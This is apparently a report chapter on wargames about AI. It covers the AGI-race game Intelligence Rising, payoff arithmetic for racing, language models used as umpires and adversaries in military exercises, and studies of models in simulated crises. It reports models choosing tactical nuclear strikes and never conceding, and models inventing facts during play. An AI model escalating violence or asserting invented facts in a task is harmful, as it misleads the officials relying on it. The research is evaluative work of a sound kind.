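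A chart like this contains a forecast. The designers deliberately made progress faster than their own median estimates, partly to surprise players and partly to keep the politics of the simulated years familiar. To their chagrin, actual progress by 2024 was closer to the faster pace than to their estimates. This supports the lower levels of the chart but provides little evidence about the levels that nobody has reached. An organiser interested in military integration would also need a separate track for adoption, because a state can have a powerful model for years before its forces are able to use it.

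Secret actions let teams break promises. If states sign a treaty on AI, the facilitator can privately ask each party whether it will comply or cheat. Cheating is easier if the players put little effort into verification during negotiations. This rule is useful in any arms control exercise because it makes a treaty's consequences depend on whether it includes inspectors.

Facilitators still have to decide a great deal. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour into the game, the US team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The ruling was plausible, but it rested on the moderator's theory of Chinese behaviour. A moderator who expected China to respond by building its own chip plants would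 have taught the players a different lesson. The three senior facilitators of Intelligence Rising have doctorates in the history and philosophy of science, computer science and information systems, but many of their rulings concern relations between great powers.

A team wins if it safely develops one of the two top technologies, or if one of its powers stays three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if anyone develops a top technology without enough safety work.

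### How the facilitators collected their lessons

Shahar Avin, James Fox and Gruetzemacher ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, with almost 200 hours of play. Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any of the games, then led an exercise to collect what the three had learned. They agreed to ask what policymakers should know, which storylines recurred and how their own views had changed. Saeri gave each facilitator a document to refresh their memory of their games. Each facilitator listed answers alone, then the three worked together on an online board to group the answers and name the groups.

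Writing the lists separately was sensible because it stopped the first speaker from setting the agenda. The raw material was weaker, since facilitators had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and had written reports for clients after about a quarter. Much of the rest depended on memory, and people tend to remember a nuclear strike in the last ten minutes better than a quiet game. Most of the findings are that something happened "often" or "usually", without a count.

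Gruetzemacher and colleagues also acknowledge that the three facilitators designed the game, decided the outcomes of players' actions and helped to write the paper. The facilitators compared notes throughout the four years, so when all three remember the same pattern, their accounts are not three independent observations.

The players were also unusual. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where many attendees already worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Most of the others were for groups such as think tanks, university and training courses, student societies and AI companies. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI or were training to do so. None of the named client categories is a government department, so the lessons may not apply to officials.

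### Races, agreements and stolen models

Races developed in nearly every game in which companies published all their research. In most games, states raced through companies by funding them, buying from them or forming partnerships with them. Direct competition between states usually required a government to nationalise its companies, and this happened in a large minority of games. The trailing side sometimes attacked the leader before it could finish.

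In almost all games, the facilitators explicitly offered the team about to deploy transformative AI the option of waiting. They recall that no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew about those risks and had argued for safety earlier. This recollection is more credible than most of the findings, because an exception would have been memorable. Some groups paused earlier, before anyone had developed the most advanced systems, and the facilitators recall that this often prevented a catastrophe.

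Agreements tended to come late. Negotiations under time pressure in the last turn usually failed to satisfy both states, and when players did sign something, at least one party generally cheated, typically a team with a lot of research capacity. In one online game, the United States spent six simulated years on a pact to stop most research into stronger AI. China had meanwhile built a large lead in cyber power, and the American players agreed to overlook Alphabet's research into a cyber weapon. Alphabet pursued AGI instead. China attacked the company's headquarters, and the United States responded with nuclear weapons.

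The facilitators concluded that a good outcome requires states to see the problem early, build trust over years and write verification into their treaties. They also came to believe that a treaty must assure both democratic and non-democratic governments that they will survive if the other side wins the AI race. Without that assurance, the losing side has a reason to start a war before it loses. All three facilitators are committed to Western values, but over the years they became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if such a treaty protected Western states. Their shift shows how much the game can affect the people who run it, but isn't enough to establish that their conclusions are right.

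Cybersecurity mattered most at the end. Teams used cyber power for espionage from the start, and the theft of AI models or research secrets was among the most common events. Players who had spent the whole game building a lead could lose it in the last turn because they had not protected it. Late in the game, one bloc was often ahead in AI and the other in cyber power, and a successful theft then changed the race at once. The facilitators thought that cyber build-ups were more destabilising than military ones, perhaps because teams can hide them. Even a ministry that distrusts this pattern could usefully ask when it would learn that someone had copied a supplier's model.

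Unexpected crises also changed the course of games. In around a third of the most recent ones, China acted against Taiwan, mainly because of competition for computing power, and seized the island's chip factories. This set American companies back but did not stop AI development. Global stability typically fell from 7 out of 10 at the start to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. US elections disrupted long-term plans, particularly when power passed from a Democrat to a Republican, because agreements with other states then became unreliable. But the facilitators also noticed that even American players were bad at switching between presidents of different parties.

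The same caution applies to China. The facilitators recall that players on the Chinese team were generally more predictable than those on the American team and took safety at least as seriously. But most of them came from Europe or the United States, and many were less comfortable in Chinese roles. Their behaviour shows how educated Western players imagine a prudent Chinese government would act, and falls short of evidence about how Beijing would act.

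### Games that continue after AGI, or start close to it

RAND designed the game Tsunami to explore how AGI would affect relations between states. National leaders in the game have to develop AGI and integrate it into their societies while facing economic, military and cultural challenges. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) draws lessons about how nations might behave as AGI is developed and deployed, and about how to design games for such policy questions. It presents the game as a way to begin exploring the uncertainties, so the lessons about nations are best read as hypotheses.

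Integrating AGI into an army and a society gives players different problems from racing to build it. A state could be the first to develop AGI and then gain little because its army distrusts the system, its workers strike or its neighbours form an alliance against it. A slower state with a calmer society might benefit more. Intelligence Rising cannot test this well, because players win by safely deploying transformative AI. If play stops there, they reasonably conclude that being first is all that matters. Adding even two turns after the first deployment gives them a reason to consider what they would do with the lead.

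The AI Futures Project has an exercise based on its AI 2027 scenario. A participant who commented on *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* recalled that it took more than six hours, compared with an hour and a half for the megagame discussed there, and thought they had learned about as much from each. In both, they wished the simulation could respond accurately to creative strategies instead of relying on a game master's quick rulings. One person's impression can't establish how long such a game should be or what players usually do in it. But extra hours do not help much if an overworked game master has to rule on all the added decisions.

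Other organisers have adapted the exercise. One animal welfare group first ran it unchanged to learn how it worked, then wrote a new scenario and played it in four rounds over three hours. This is a practical way to start, and it also shows how easily one group can adopt another's starting narrative. A game that begins from AI 2027 builds in that story's assumptions about the speed of AI progress, and players who disagree with them have to object before the first turn.

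### How the rules decide whether players race

Several findings from Intelligence Rising partly restate its rules. The designers wrote the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, and then observed that governments usually fell behind. Players found it easier to nationalise companies in China than in the United States, but facilitators made American attempts pass extra checks that represented opposition in Congress or the courts. The team that was behind often attacked the leader, but it knew from the rules that the leader was about to win. These assumptions may all be realistic, but repeating the game 43 times could not test them because they were present every time.

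One of the American players in the game with the failed pact complained afterwards that the rules allowed one side to win or everyone to lose, but not everyone to win. The player had wanted to cooperate and was unnerved by how easily they gave that up. They might have behaved differently if the rules had included a shared victory.

RAND has modelled the race to AGI as a trade-off between the benefit of being first and the perceived risk. It concludes that incentives will favour faster development until states have ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the dangers. The example below is much simpler, and all its numbers are invented, but it shows how sensitive the decision to race can be.

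Two states are developing AGI. Each can do the safety work or skip it to save time. Finishing first is worth 100 points and finishing second is worth 40, but both states score zero if there is a catastrophe. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one skips the safety work, that state always finishes first. Each state that skips the work adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe.

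If the rival does the safety work, a state that also does it can expect 70 points, the average of 100 for finishing first and 40 for finishing second. A state that skips the work finishes first but has a 10% chance of a catastrophe, so it can expect 90 (100 × 0.9). If the rival skips the work, a state that does it finishes second and can expect 36 (40 × 0.9). If both skip it, the chance of catastrophe rises to 20%, and each can expect 56 (70 × 0.8). Each state therefore does better by skipping the work whatever its rival does, even though both would do better if neither skipped it.

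The next table changes one number at a time and leaves the rest as they were. Each cell gives the expected points for doing the safety work, then for skipping it.

| Setting | Rival does the safety work | Rival skips it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 70 or 90 | 36 or 56 | Skip it |
| Each racing state adds 40 percentage points of risk, up from 10 | 70 or 60 | 24 or 14 | Do it |
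| Second place is worth 85, up from 40 | 92.5 or 90 | 76.5 or 74 | Do it |
| Safety work costs less time, so a careful state still beats a racing one 40% of the time | 70 or 68.4 | 57.6 or 56 | Do it |

Any one of the three changes reverses the sensible choice, whatever the rival does. A designer who believes AGI is very dangerous will probably choose something like the second row, and the players will look responsible. A designer who believes the winner will dominate the world will make second place worth very little, and the same players could then choose to race. If second place is worth nothing, racing remains the better choice until each racing state adds 50 percentage points of risk.

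The third row resembles what the facilitators of Intelligence Rising recommend. A treaty that protects the losing state raises the value of second place, which makes caution less risky. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) makes a change closer to the second row. Root models the race as a series of formal games, then adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and the spread of the technology, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. Officials who disagree about whether to race may therefore be assuming different values for a number that neither has stated.

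The instructions given to players can influence a game as much as points do. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* reports a series of simulated crises with AI models playing states. In the first two tests, the states set their own agendas and avoided escalation, even after the organisers gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third, the organisers told Red to resolve a long-standing dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed. AI models may take such an instruction more literally than officials would, but many role briefs for human players contain a similar one.

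Victory conditions make each player start looking for someone to sabotage. Removing them is an obvious remedy, but the designer of the megagame thinks the players wouldn't be satisfied, even though the game would feel more "scientific". A reasonable compromise for a ministry is to give every team its own goals, make some of them compatible, and include at least one ending in which several teams succeed.

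The organisers should also write down the value of finishing first and second, the time that safety work takes and the odds of a catastrophe, and show players these numbers after the game. If there is time for a second session, they can change one number and run the game again with a new group. If the second group stops racing, the ministry has learned which assumption its policy depends on. If both groups race, the organisers can ask the players how high the risk would have to be before they stopped, and compare the answers with the odds in the rules.

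## Using AI models as players and umpires

In a longer strategy game, one game master may have to rule on dozens of actions, and replaying the game with one rule changed requires another group of busy people. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could ease both problems. Organisers now use them to write injects, play an adversary, stand in for a player's staff, adjudicate and summarise. The harm from an error depends on the job. A poor inject wastes ten minutes, but an unrealistic adversary can mislead a room of officers about how Russia behaves.

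| Job | What goes in | What comes out | What a person must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing injects | The scenario, the players' latest decisions and the aim of the exercise | A news report, intelligence summary or order | Whether it bears on the intended decision and fits the established facts |
| Playing an adversary | The state's aims, leaders and limits, and what it knows | One set of actions per turn, with reasons | Facts, legal claims and whether the actions serve a stated goal |
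| Standing in for staff | A player's question and any reference documents | Facts, options or a draft | Sources, and whether the options all lean one way |
| Adjudicating | Both sides' plans, the rules and the capability sheet | An outcome, losses and a reason | Whether the forces could have done it, and whether a second try gives the same ruling |
| Summarising | Notes, orders and transcripts | A list of findings | Whether each finding traces back to something a player did, and what is missing |

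### Model-assisted umpires in the US armed forces

The US Army War College has tried using an AI model to assist the umpires in Pacific Strategy, a three-day game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, according to the organisers' account in War Room, the college's online journal. Each team briefs the instructors for 30 minutes and hands in a map and a written plan, usually of five to ten pages. The instructors upload both plans to a model that already has the course material, the scenario book and each team's private instructions. The model looks for points where the plans conflict, recommends an outcome, and drafts a timeline and an intelligence report for the players. When the plans led to large-scale combat, the instructors decided the result and the model estimated the losses. In one report, China lost about 70% of two amphibious brigades in a failed landing in southern Taiwan.

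The instructors gave the model no criteria for comparing the plans. It judged them on how they balanced risk and decisiveness, coordinated different kinds of forces, and worked with allies. The organisers noticed that these criteria resemble the college's curriculum, which they had loaded into the model. A team that has learned the course's vocabulary may therefore do well even if its plan would not stop a landing.

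Instructors had to correct hallucinations, invented details that a model presents as fact. They also changed some outcomes deliberately, for instance to make a team spend resources on recovering a disabled ship. The government-provided tool kept freezing, so the instructors moved to commercial models, often on their own subscriptions. The material was unclassified, but they worried that it could reveal how American officers think. They call the results "universally positive" but report no test scores, survey or comparison with seminars that played without a model.

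In November 2025, 32 students at the Army's Command and General Staff College played nine turns of an AI-assisted game in a day, at about 20 minutes each, according to Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*. In the college's usual dice-driven games, students play about two turns a day. Students entered their plans, received about a page and a half of results, and questioned the model further. Students and instructors built the tool in little more than a week, and everyone had two hours of teaching on AI beforehand.

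The extra turns give students more practice. Hauck also reports that the game deepened students' understanding of doctrine and exposed blind spots in their plans, but these are the organisers' claims, made without a comparison group. Playing nine quick turns could improve students' planning or only teach them to write plans that the tool favours.

The US Air Force first used WarMatrix, a system that combines AI with existing simulations, in a two-week wargame that ended on 27 March 2026. More than 150 people took part and completed more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of simulated time. Physics-based simulations informed the rulings. They are a sounder basis for combat results than a language model alone because they can draw on data about a missile's range and speed. The Air Force says people remained central to planning and adjudication. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases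 new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026) claims greater speed, transparency and auditability but gives no timings, error rates or comparison with earlier games.

### Whether an AI umpire agrees with itself

None of these organisers reports giving the same plans to the umpire twice. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, ran that test on 378 player actions from nine runs of a matrix-style game. Players state the odds of success for each action, a rulebook converts the odds into a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die determines whether the action succeeds. Epstein kept the actions and dice rolls fixed and had two recent models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, make the rulings.

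In one version, the model started from the rulebook's target and could adjust it. In the other, it set the target itself, much like an umpire in free Kriegsspiel. When the same model ruled on the same actions again, 3% to 6% of outcomes changed in the first version (one to three of the 42 actions in each game) and 14% to 16% changed in the second (about six). Switching to the other company's model added only about three percentage points to the share of changed outcomes, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference. Organisers should therefore write down the rules for rulings before considering which model to buy.

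The overall success rate can hide these changes. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose by only eight, because 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures. One of the game's published findings depended on just 15 rulings, and it appeared in six to nine of the nine games, depending on the umpire and the attempt. The panel's models could answer "not sure" but never did, so people will have to pick out the hard cases themselves.

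Epstein measured consistency, not correctness. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and Epstein works with the project that built the game engine. No human umpires ruled on the same actions, so the test doesn't show whether people would contradict themselves less.

### Staff assistants and summaries

Snow Globe is a system for open-ended wargames from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies. It can write injects, play adversaries, adjudicate and run whole games without people. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes how In-Q-Tel and the CIA used it in April 2025 to give six players AI assistants. Players chose from six temperaments, including a Pacifist, an Aggressor and a Tactician, and used the assistants to find facts, compare options and draft recommendations.

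Players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and three-quarters said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. Three-quarters of the six players is not a whole number, so probably only four answered the survey. All respondents thought their assistant "seemed accurate", but Brennan and colleagues do not report checking its answers. Only one player, who had much more experience in writing instructions for AI, asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning. Organisers could include that request in the sample questions they give to every player.

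In earlier testing, the team tried Mistral 7B, a small model that can run on modest hardware. Its answers often leaned towards diplomatic negotiation even when this contradicted its assigned temperament. A larger model did this less. An official advised by an "Aggressor" with this bias could wrongly conclude that even hawks favoured talks.

Brennan and colleagues consider hallucination an advantage in wargames, because a model can invent a plausible history and politics for a fictional country. This is reasonable for injects, but a player who asks about the range of a real missile needs the true figure. Organisers should tell players which questions the assistant may answer with invented details.

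The US Naval War College tested a summarising tool called MAGE in Global 21, a game with more than 700 participants that ran for nine 20-hour days. Analysts uploaded game data to MAGE and kept its findings separate from their own so that they could compare the two. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk warn in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* that such tools can have difficulty identifying which player decisions mattered. The AI and simulation tools also required more computers, specialists and space, so automation may not make a large game cheaper.

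### George Mason University's two games

AI opponents are attractive because few human experts can play an adversary. *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that US Marines and other service members will play against an AI-controlled enemy in simulations with drone swarms and carrier groups. But an AI that plays well in a simulated battle may still imitate a particular government poorly.

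*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 test by George Mason University's National Security Institute in which an off-the-shelf version of ChatGPT played Russia. It faced 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under naval escort. Each turn, the AI's instructions required it to weigh Russia's priorities, the influence of its institutions and the risk of escalation before producing a single national decision. The participants had 30 minutes to agree on a response.

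When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, stopped Arctic crude oil exports, and staged film that made the boarding look like aggression. The attachés then split between those who wanted to keep up the pressure and those who feared losing the public argument.

The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia recognised the ambiguity and deniable pressure as Russian, but the specialists found the AI too logical. It never made a nuclear threat or used a private channel between leaders, and its Russia had no corruption, supply failures or officers passing false reports up the chain. Much of this came from the instructions, which penalised escalation and gave Vladimir Putin's regime the greatest weight without describing how he makes decisions. The AI's restraint is therefore weak evidence about both Russia and the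 model.

It also made factual mistakes. It offered Poland better terms for Russian liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland, and based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a maritime safety convention that does not provide for such zones. A gamemaster had reviewed the AI's moves only lightly, and Latvia's attaché noticed the legal error during play. Less expert players might have spent a turn negotiating over the zone.

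The game showed that a model can give experienced officers difficult choices for five turns. No human team played Russia in the same crisis, so the game did not show whether the AI played Russia better or worse than the usual substitute, a Western expert.

In December 2023 the university compared a human security council with one played by GPT-4. Jaffer and Jones (2024), in *Artificial Instinct*, describe a crisis in the Taiwan Strait that each council faced separately, with people playing China. The human council threatened force, used offensive cyber operations and escorted ships through a Chinese blockade, while the AI council emphasised high-level talks. China backed down when it faced the human council, but attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu in preparation for invading Taiwan when it faced the AI council.

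These games are weak evidence that caution invited the attack, because each council played only once, and the same American staff played China against both and were present for some of the human council's discussions. The evidence that the AI is useful as an adviser is stronger. It proposed evacuation plans and a public communications campaign that the human council had not considered, and the players said they would probably have considered such proposals and often adopted them. It also left some questions unanswered, so officials using such an adviser need to check for missing answers.

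### Simulated players compared with experts

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) provides a much larger comparison. Its 214 human participants had backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence or academia, and played in 48 teams. In the scenario, a US carrier group meets many Chinese militia boats near Taiwan in 2026. Teams first recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. They then learned that the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and chose a response again. Three OpenAI models played the same game by simulating a discussion among six players and choosing from the same 21 actions. Each model played 80 games in each version of the set-up.

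| Measure | Human teams | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, out of 21, with no significant difference from human teams in how often players chose them | – | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| Chance of an aggressive second move after an aggressive first move | 94% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Chance of an aggressive second move after a de-escalatory first move | 65% | 85% | 73% | 86% |

GPT-4o, the newest of the three models, matched people on fewer actions than the other two did, so a more capable model does not necessarily behave more like a person. A match means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and with 48 human teams, real differences are easy to miss.

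All three models chose "Hold fire unless fired upon" more often than people did, and after the misfire all three were more likely to increase defence production. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets automatically. GPT-3.5 was more likely than the other two models to fire on the Chinese boats.

The simulated players' backgrounds made no significant difference to their choices, even when Lamparth and colleagues described whole teams as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths". The players also rarely disagreed, a pattern the paper calls "farcical harmony". An organiser who wants to see where a general and a diplomat would disagree may therefore get the same opinion from both. The Snow Globe assistants did respond in distinctive ways, but their users were asking for advice. Lamparth and colleagues counted the teams' final choices, and a persona can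 change a model's wording without changing what it chooses.

These results describe models available in 2024. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with human results in four crisis simulations. The models' choices were close to people's in the opening rounds and then diverged. Their explanations emphasised stability, coordination and reducing risk, with little adversarial reasoning. Testers who check only the opening turn could therefore approve a model that behaves quite differently by the fourth.

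### Models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Their 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

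Each model led a state 14 times. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 12 of these appearances, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in nine. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because a rule for random accidents escalated its choices, which were already extreme. No model picked any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and lost all four of those games against other models. Under a deadline, it used them in all eight appearances and won six of the games. Payne cautions that each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

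Commentators often cite a 95% figure from this study, but with different meanings. In Payne's main results, it is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts and threats. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, also use it for the share of games with tactical nuclear use. Anyone who cites the figure in a briefing should say which share they mean.

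Payne's models were willing to escalate, whereas the AI in both George Mason games was cautious. Differences between the models may explain part of this contrast, but so may their instructions. In the simulated crises described in the previous section, nuclear strikes followed only after the organisers told one side to settle a dispute on its own terms. On this basis, War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* suggests that escalation comes from a game's objectives and not from a model's disposition. It contrasts this with Panda and Reddie's explanation that models learn from texts full of deterrence theory and coercion. However, the organisers ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways: players had no set goals at first, and they wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. The cause is still unknown, so any description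 of a model as hawkish or cautious should also describe the game.

### What thousands of runs are worth

Using models as players makes it cheap to repeat a game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports that fairly small models can finish a game of Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, for about $1. RAND needed 50 people to play its rogue-agent scenario four times. With models, an organiser could change one rule and replay a game hundreds of times, looking for a role with nothing to do or a strategy that always wins. Lamparth and colleagues advise against using models in place of human judgement, but accept that models could help states test more scenarios and more ways to avoid accidental escalation.

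But repeating a game doesn't make a model resemble an adversary. Panda and Reddie argue that such games provide data about language models, not about the human behaviour behind wars. Cohen (2026) goes further in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, arguing that even a model that could mirror human decisions would not capture how odd people are, alone and in groups.

More runs of a game give a more precise estimate of how the AI model behaves, but they do not make the model behave more like a real government. Suppose a government would escalate in 30% of crises like the one in the game, while the model playing it escalates in 80%. After 20 runs, an analyst can estimate the model's rate to within about 18 percentage points. After 2,000 runs the margin is under two points, which makes the result look more convincing, but the estimate is still about 50 points above the government's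 real rate.

Running a game many times is therefore most useful for learning about the game itself or about the models. A ministry that plans to let a model advise its crisis committee should study how that model behaves. The model's behavior is much weaker evidence of what the Russian or Chinese government would do.

Using AI opponents in training carries a further risk, because players adapt to whatever opponent they face. Officers who repeatedly beat an AI-played Russia that never lashes out are practising against an unrealistic opponent. Human opponents have habits too, and Americans playing China may well bring American assumptions. But those habits vary from person to person, whereas several war colleges could easily end up using the same model and teaching the same mistake to a generation of officers.

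### Checks before relying on a model

An organiser can do most of these checks in the weeks before an exercise:

1. Give the AI umpire the same 20 actions twice, with the same dice rolls. Where the outcomes differ, write a rule or have a person decide.
2. Replace a cautious leader in the adversary's brief with a reckless one and leave everything else alone. If the moves stay the same, the model is not using that part of the brief.
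3. Play with and without a deadline, and with a softer objective. If the ending changes, the organisers' wording may be producing the result they planned to study.
4. Try the model on past crises. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models' choices with those of real governments in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. Change the names and dates, because the model has probably read how a famous crisis ended.
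5. Ask a country specialist to play the same role for all the planned turns. Other specialists should then judge both sets of moves without knowing which came from the model.
6. Give a named person enough time to check facts and the authority to hold back a move before players see it.
7. Record the exact model version, instructions and settings, and repeat the checks if the supplier updates the model. Epstein did not record exact versions, so others may be unable to repeat his test precisely.
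8. Find out where the supplier stores the players' plans, and who can read them.
9. After play, show players the adversary's instructions, including anything that rewarded or penalised escalation.

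## What players do when armed forces field AI

An AI model played Russia in Wolfe's test with NATO attachés, but in the games below, the forces in the scenario use AI to aim a ship's missiles or to help a rival's generals interpret a crisis. Players must decide how much authority to give their own systems and how to interpret the enemy's. The games' results differ on whether AI makes crises worse, and much of the difference comes from the games' designs.

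### How much authority players hand over

Lamparth and colleagues used a US–China game to compare people with language models, and the game also provides evidence about how people behave. The Hoover Institution (2023), a think tank at Stanford University, runs the game and has put its player slides online, so an instructor can reuse the briefing.

In one scenario, players act as deputy cabinet officials advising the president. Chinese militia boats have crowded a US carrier group and fired at a helicopter, without hitting anyone. The crews are overworked and the ships' defences are too slow. The group's commander wants to switch on an AI system that links the defences of all the ships, ranks targets and tells friend from foe. The system has passed its tests, but nobody has used it in a crisis. It improves combat effectiveness by 25% to 30% when it operates without human approval. The president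 wants to protect American lives first, then limit damage to the ships, then avoid escalation.

Teams may select several of seven orders. Under one, the AI chooses targets and fires. Under another, it chooses targets and a person fires, and under a third, people do both. The other four are rules for when the ships may shoot.

The organisers told teams, at random, that the system assessed threats correctly either 70–85% or 95–99% of the time, and that its crew had either basic or thorough training. Neither fact had a statistically significant effect on what the human teams recommended. The result for accuracy is surprising, because the weaker system misjudges 15–30% of threats and the better one only 1–5%. Players may have thought that accuracy mattered less if a person kept control of firing, or they may have distrusted any figure from peacetime tests. The briefing also doesn't say whether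 the system more often misses missiles or shoots at fishing boats, which would matter a great deal to a careful player. Or accuracy may have had an effect that the experiment was too small to detect. Only about 24 of the 48 teams saw each level of accuracy, so a difference of 25 percentage points in how often teams chose an order could easily go unnoticed.

*How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026) describes a session in autumn 2025 in which a Vox reporter played a version of the game from the Chinese side, alongside China specialists and political staffers from both American parties. The players took the role of vice chairs of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, and advised Xi Jinping. Their AI had reached 95% accuracy in tests. The reporter's group decided to use it but required a human order before it fired. All the other groups also kept a human in the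 loop, and none changed this as the crisis grew more dangerous.

This suggests that policy specialists in Washington are reluctant to let a machine fire on its own, even when they are playing China. It's weaker evidence of how officers at sea would act, because the players chose a setting while sitting at a conference table and then didn't have to approve targets every few seconds. In the game, human approval covers both a careful check and a tired lieutenant pressing "yes".

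The script makes the AI misfire whatever the players recommend. In the American version, the president switches the AI on regardless of their advice. In the Chinese version, the AI kills American service members even though the reporter's group had insisted on requiring a human order. The facilitator should explain that the organisers wrote this outcome, so it isn't evidence against human control.

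### Autonomy as a signal

In the earlier RAND game about AI and deterrence that Yuna Wong described, players signalled resolve and commitment by changing how freely their autonomous systems operated. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) analyses the game.

Cold War strategists compared this kind of signal to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver can no longer hope that the first will swerve. But the signal works only if the other driver sees and understands it. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting deterrence signals, particularly signals of de-escalation. For example, if a captain turned his ship away to show restraint, an opposing officer could recognise the gesture, but a tracking system might record only a new course.

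The fighting in the game killed people, though the designers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anybody caring. Wong told RAND that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature" and that it was a different game afterwards. The machines had escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage. Speed therefore seems to have carried the fighting past a point where players might have paused, and the deaths then made it harder to stop.

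RAND calls the report exploratory. It concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation in the game and could do so in reality. Even the claim about the game calls for some caution, because the report does not compare this crisis with an identical one fought at human speed, and players with crewed ships might have killed people too. The report recommends more games, along with tests of whether new weapons and operating concepts tend to escalate a conflict.

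Two other findings are that crewed systems may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look to others like a weaker commitment. Both can be true if enemies and allies care about different things. An attacker may fear the consequences of killing sailors, while an ally may only want to know that the ships will come. A ministry that plans to replace a crewed patrol with drones could test both findings by having one team judge deterrence and another judge commitment.

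RAND has also examined fielded AI at a much smaller scale. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. They changed the rules and the odds in each engagement to represent the vehicles' capabilities. Such a game can teach a company commander how to use the vehicles, but their performance in the game depends heavily on the odds the researchers chose.

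If machines leave no time to pause in a crisis, governments could agree on rules beforehand. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming programme, and Shugart, a retired submarine commander, built an exercise around such rules. It is set six years ahead, with a US carrier group supporting the Philippines in the South China Sea, where the United States and China both have large fleets of uncrewed submarines, boats and aircraft. Some existing agreements require precautions that an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as keeping a lookout on duty, and others cover only crewed ships and aircraft (Breaking Defense, 2024). Shugart's proposals ranged from an American statement of new norms to long negotiations with China. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, which contains notes from a workshop on such measures, opens with a very similar crisis. In this setting,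 players can work on concrete problems, such as how a drone boat should show that it is backing off.

### Choosing and hiding AI in the REAIM game

The Dutch REAIM game gives players more choices about AI than the other games do. In each of its three turns, players representing states, companies and other factions decide which AI to acquire, which units should carry it and when to reveal it.

States and companies can research AI, while the other factions have to obtain it by other means, such as a deal. Capabilities have three levels, which become available in the first, second and third turns respectively. A ship can carry up to four capabilities, an armoured vehicle three, an aircraft two and a group of 20 to 40 people only one. A state that wants its infantry to benefit from AI therefore has to be very selective.

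The research rules reward waiting and cooperation. A project's basic chance of success rises by 10 percentage points for each faction that already has the capability, and by another 10 if factions research it together, up to a limit of 80%. If a project starts at 40%, a state that waits until two others have succeeded has a 60% chance, or 70% with a partner. A faction that works alone, makes one attempt per turn and has a 40% chance each time will reach level three only 6.4% of the time (0.4³). With an 80% chance each time, the figure is 51.2%. If players share their AI, the instructor should ask whether they did so because they thought it was responsible or because the rules reward it.

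Law also affects how players use AI. In the game, de Nooijer and Stolk treat a weapon as unlawful, whether or not it uses AI, if it is indiscriminate by nature, causes unnecessary suffering or has harmful effects that nobody can control. Each faction has its own attitude to international law. Game Control, the team of umpires, also tracks the stability of each society and the local population's support for the rival factions, so a state can lose public confidence even if its attack succeeds.

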